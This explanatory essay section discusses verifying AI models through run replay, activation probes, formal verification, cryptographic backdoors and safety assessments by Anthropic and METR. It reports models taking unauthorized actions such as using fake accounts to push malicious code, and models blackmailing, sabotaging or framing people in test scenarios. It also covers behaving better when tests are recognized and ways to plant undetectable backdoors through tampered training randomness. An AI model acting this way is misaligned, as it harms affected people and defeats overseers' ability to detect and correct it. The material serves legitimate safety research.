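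Reading transcripts on this scale is expensive. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that METR used about $400,000 of API credits to investigate an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models. OpenAI supplied the credits, and METR used a model from the same family as the one that took part in the attack. Replay could give an outside investigator some independence by showing that the logs it received came from the stated model, though it wouldn't show that the company had handed over all the logs.

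The AISI test of Mythos 5 also shows how replaying a run differs from repeating the test. In nine of 43 runs, the model took unauthorized actions that affected real people and organizations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that in one case it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. An auditor who replayed one of the other 34 runs with its recorded seed and tool replies would see no such actions, however many times they replayed it. To estimate how often the model misbehaves, evaluators need new runs with new seeds. The estimate from these 43 runs is 21%, with an uncertainty range of roughly 11% to 35%.

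AISI and Anthropic both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models they compared. XenoSpectrum reports that the two organizations disagree about why newer models behaved better. Training may have improved them, or they may have noticed that they were in a test. Replaying the transcripts can't settle this, because the text would be the same either way. But an investigator can replay a transcript up to just before a decision, remove the clues that suggest a test, and let the model continue many times with different seeds. If the model misbehaves more often without the clues, awareness of the test is a likely explanation. If nothing changes, awareness could still be the explanation, because the investigator may have missed a clue.

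### Having every activation

Serving systems throw away nearly all activations as soon as they have produced a token. In Llama-3.1-8B, the numbers that pass from layer to layer take up about 262 kilobytes per token (32 layers, 4,096 numbers each, two bytes per number). A 6,000-token request therefore produces about 1.6 gigabytes of them, while the tokens fit into about 24 kilobytes. With replay, a company can store only the text and regenerate the activations for any conversation that researchers later want to study.

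Researchers can train a small classifier, called a probe, to recognize from a model's activations whether the model is, say, writing something it has been trained to treat as false. They can also change some of those activations partway through a forward pass and see how the answer changes, which is better evidence of cause and effect than a correlation. With exact replay, any difference in the result comes from the researcher's change and not from rounding.

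But an activation of 0.37 in layer 20 has no meaning on its own, and researchers have to work out what a pattern of thousands of such numbers represents. One method is to train a language model, called an activation oracle, to read another model's activations and answer questions about them in ordinary words.

MINT Research's *Alignment and Control* (2026) describes an experiment by Fornasiere and colleagues that found a blind spot in this method. They trained an oracle from each of two OLMo-2 models, one fixated on Italian food and the other on military submarines. Each oracle was good at detecting the other model's fixation but often missed the fixation of the model it was trained from. Twenty more models, each with a secret word, showed the same pattern.

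These are harmless quirks that the researchers planted, so the result may not carry over to a model with dangerous aims. If it does, an auditor couldn't safely build an oracle from the model under suspicion. The auditor would need a related model known to be free of the problem, which is hard to find without a reliable way to check for it. Replay would give the oracle exactly the right activations in either case.

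### Proving a property for a range of inputs

Formal verification aims to prove that a network behaves in a certain way for every input in a range. The simplest method works out the lowest and highest values each number in the network can take.

Consider a network with two inputs, x₁ between 1 and 2 and x₂ between 0 and 1. It computes

a = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), b = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), y = b − a

where ReLU is a common operation that replaces negative numbers with zero. Suppose a verifier wants to prove that y never falls below −0.75.

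1. The difference x₁ − x₂ is at least 1 − 1 = 0 and at most 2 − 0 = 2. It is never negative, so ReLU changes nothing and a lies between 0 and 2.
2. The sum x₁ + x₂ lies between 1 and 3, and so does b.
3. The output y is therefore at least 1 − 2 = −1 and at most 3 − 0 = 3.

These bounds are correct but too loose for the proof. For y to reach −1, a would have to be 2, which requires x₁ = 2, while b would have to be 1, which requires x₁ = 1. The method treats a and b as if they could vary separately. Cutting each input range in half and repeating the calculation for the four combinations gives a lowest bound of −0.5, which proves the claim. A better method tracks how each number depends on the inputs. This gives y = 2x₂, so y lies between 0 and 2.

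Larger networks are harder to verify because the inputs to many ReLUs can be either positive or negative. Each of these ReLUs creates two cases, so 50 of them can create about 10¹⁵ combinations. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, proved that checking such properties is NP-complete, which means no known method is fast in every case. They still verified properties of networks with 300 ReLUs each, designed for an aircraft collision-avoidance system. One property was that the network never advises "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, within stated ranges of distance and speed.

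Verifiers have improved a lot since then. α,β-CROWN, which has repeatedly won the field's annual competition, handles image classifiers with millions of weights. Competition tasks have included a classifier with about 138 million weights, though only for small changes to the image. The 401-billion-parameter model in the FlashProve tests is about 2,900 times as large. The range of inputs is also much wider for a language model. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible 20-token prompts, and prompts that look similar can require very different answers.

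A faster verifier would still need a property to prove. Such a property is easy to state for the aircraft system because the aircraft's positions are numbers and "clear of conflict" is one of five possible outputs. For a language model, someone would have to write a rule that decides whether any answer to any prompt is acceptable. Whether an answer is deceptive, for example, depends on what is true, what the user already knows and what the user will do with it. Developers could train a second model to judge the answers and prove that it approves all of them, but the proof would depend on the second model being right. Singapore AISI's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats defining a system's purpose and assessing whether it works as specified as separate areas of research. Formal methods help with the assessment, but only after someone has defined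 the purpose.

Narrow rules are easier to write, such as a rule that an agent never makes a payment without a manager's approval. But ordinary software between the agent and the bank can enforce that rule whatever the model does, so there is little need to prove anything about the weights. A proof would help most with questions such as whether a model gives honest advice, but nobody has a precise rule for these.

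### Backdoors that tests can't find

A dishonest developer could have built the coding assistant with a secret trigger. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) asked whether a sufficiently skilled auditor could always find such a backdoor. They proved two results about classifiers, which are models that sort inputs into categories.

The result for auditors who can only query the model applies to any classifier. A malicious developer can add a backdoor such that no efficient method can find even one input on which the original and the backdoored version differ. The developer can then use a secret key to change almost any input slightly so that the model gives the answer the developer wants. The proof assumes that secure digital signatures exist, as does much of internet security. It doesn't rule out that someone who reads the weights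 might notice the added parts.

The result for auditors who have the weights and the training data is more limited. It covers certain shallow models built from randomly chosen features, mainly ones trained with random Fourier features. For these models, no efficient test can distinguish a backdoored model from an honestly trained one if a particular problem about high-dimensional lattices is as hard as cryptographers believe. The developer plants the backdoor by following the official training procedure and tampering only with its random numbers.

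Neither result shows that all backdoors are undetectable, or that frontier language models have any. But in *Unelicitable Backdoors in Language Models via Cryptographic Transformer Circuits*, Draguns and colleagues (2024) built a related kind of backdoor into transformers, the type of network used in current language models. Their design prevents an auditor who has the weights but not the key from triggering the backdoor.

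The result about queries means that an auditor could replay any realistic number of extra test prompts and see only good behaviour. Replaying the training run with the recorded random numbers would also give a match, because tampered numbers reproduce as well as untampered ones. The rules for training records can defend against this tampering by requiring the developer to generate all random numbers with a known generator from a short seed that someone else chooses. The developer would then have practically no room to plant a backdoor through the random numbers, but could still plant one through the training data.

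### What Rice's theorem rules out

People sometimes argue that verifying alignment is impossible in principle because of a theorem Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. The theorem covers properties of what a program computes, such as whether it ever outputs the number 7. If some programs have such a property and others don't, no single method can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property. This is also why no general method can recognize every program that trains a model.

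The theorem doesn't apply to one fixed, finite model. A language model accepts texts up to a maximum length, made from a fixed list of tokens, so it has a finite number of possible inputs. With a fixed seed and fixed arithmetic, it gives one output for each. If someone could define an acceptable output, an auditor could in principle check the output for every input, so the question is decidable.

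Checking a model on every possible input would take far too long. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ texts of exactly 1,000 tokens, while the observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms. The obstacle for a finite model is therefore the amount of computation, which developers can sometimes reduce, rather than a theorem that makes verification impossible. They could, for example, design a model whose behaviour is easier to prove things about. Rice's theorem doesn't forbid this, since it only rules out a method that works for all programs.

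An agent that can write to and read from an unlimited external memory is closer to a general-purpose program, and the theorem applies to the whole class of such agents. Real agents have limited disks, but they have so many possible states that the limit makes no practical difference.

### What current safety judgments rest on

Nobody has a proof that a frontier model is aligned, so companies and evaluators argue from several kinds of partial evidence. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, sets out such an argument for its own models. Its main claims are mostly statements about likelihood. Replay could support some of them:

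| Claim in the report | What replay could add |
|---|---|
| Models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly | Evidence that the tests used the stated weights |
| Severe misalignment that is present in all settings and still unknown is very unlikely | Activations for researchers who look for it |
| Expected harm from severe, unknown misalignment that appears only in some contexts is low | Exact reconstruction of any case that comes to light |
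| Safeguards such as monitoring are likely to prevent catastrophic harm from several types of misalignment | Evidence that the logs contain what the model wrote |
| Risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low | A check that training followed the declared code and data |

Replay helps most with the claim about deliberate engineering, because that claim is about how the model was made. The other claims depend mainly on what the model can do and would do. The report also lists ways the argument could fail. For example, models may recognize tests more often than Anthropic believes, and some context-dependent misalignment may be harder to find than expected.

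METR has reviewed two of Anthropic's assessments. In March, METR (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned actions by Claude Opus 4.6 was "very low but not negligible". It disagreed mainly about how sensitive Anthropic's alignment tests were, since the model might have behaved better because it recognized them. METR also knew of minor misbehaviour that the tests had missed and suspected there was more. It was more confident because the public had already used the model for weeks without a major incident.

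METR's review of the August report, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), came out in October. The reviewers again agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low, but they based this view mainly on the models' limited abilities, and much less on safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. They describe their review as relatively lightweight and based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but it made no redactions, and METR didn't change its conclusions.

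If the judgment depends mainly on limited abilities, it will weaken as models improve. Better replay wouldn't strengthen it much, because METR's doubts were about what the tests could detect and didn't depend on which model Anthropic had tested.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) shows how a correct test score can mislead. The study used fictional scenarios in which a model has a strong goal and a chance to pursue it by blackmail, sabotage or framing someone. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of cases. Training it on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the assistant resisted the temptation reduced the rate to 15%. When the example answers also explained the ethical reasons for resisting, the rate fell to about 3%, and with more of this data to about 1%.

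The improvement was narrower than these figures suggest. Kutasov and colleagues report that training directly on scenarios like those in the test did not reduce misalignment in separate automated audits. They call this risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much overall. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had such training, almost never used blackmail in the test. But in situations far from its training data, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which hadn't had that training.

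A cryptographic certificate for the 1% score would be valid, because the specified weights would have produced the recorded answers to the test questions. It would still give a customer the wrong impression of how the model behaves outside the test.

The team also wrote conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives careful advice, which is very different from the test, where the model itself has to act. Training on about 3 million tokens of these conversations produced the same test result as training on 85 million tokens of test-like scenarios, and the model also did better on an older version of Anthropic's automated alignment assessment. So a good score is better evidence of alignment if the developer did not train on anything like the test. A verified training record would let an evaluator check this by searching the data for similar scenarios, which is one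 of the most useful things replay could do for alignment research.

The evaluator would need the whole training record. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about their intended values before the usual alignment training. Two models with identical alignment training could end up with different values, depending on the earlier documents. An evaluator who saw only the data from the last stage could not use it to tell the two models apart.

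Testing also keeps revealing new problems. A year after the first blackmail experiments, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, described four more failures in frontier models working as agents, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud. Evaluators found these failures by writing new scenarios, and there is no reason to think they found them all.

### Is verified identity a precondition for assurance?

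Some researchers think every other assurance depends on verified computation. Tests, activation studies and formal proofs concern a particular set of weights, so they are worthless to a user who is talking to a different model. Ansari lists operators who lie about which model they run among the threats regulators must plan for. As described earlier, Baker and colleagues also start their evaluation of a model from accurate declarations.

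The opposing worry is that verification will create false confidence. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks outside evaluators have a valuable role but fears that the science doesn't yet support talk of "verifying" and "auditing". Companies don't usually make standardized claims about risk that an auditor could confirm or refute. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model might try to escape human control. It's also hard to tell whether training has simply taught models to do well on the alignment tests that companies report, so an auditor might confirm every detail of a test that measures the wrong thing.

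Some assurance is possible without verifying which model is running. A bank that lets an agent propose payments but never make them gets some protection whichever model it uses. METR reached its best guess about Anthropic's models without any cryptographic evidence of identity. But METR could draw on Anthropic's account of its models, and a rival government would have no reason to accept it. Verifying identity becomes essential when one party has to rely on tests of another party's model and doesn't trust that party to deploy the model the evaluators tested.

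Cotra's worry is a reason to state what was verified whenever a model is labeled "verified." It is not a reason to avoid building replay systems, which take different skills from designing better alignment tests and can proceed alongside them. SB 813, which California's legislature passed in August 2026, would have the state certify independent organizations by January 2028 to test frontier models, according to Stan's account of the bill. The science that Cotra finds lacking has no such deadline. These organizations will find it much easier to confirm which model ran than to judge how it will behave, so their certificates should list the weights, settings and tests separately from any conclusion about safety.
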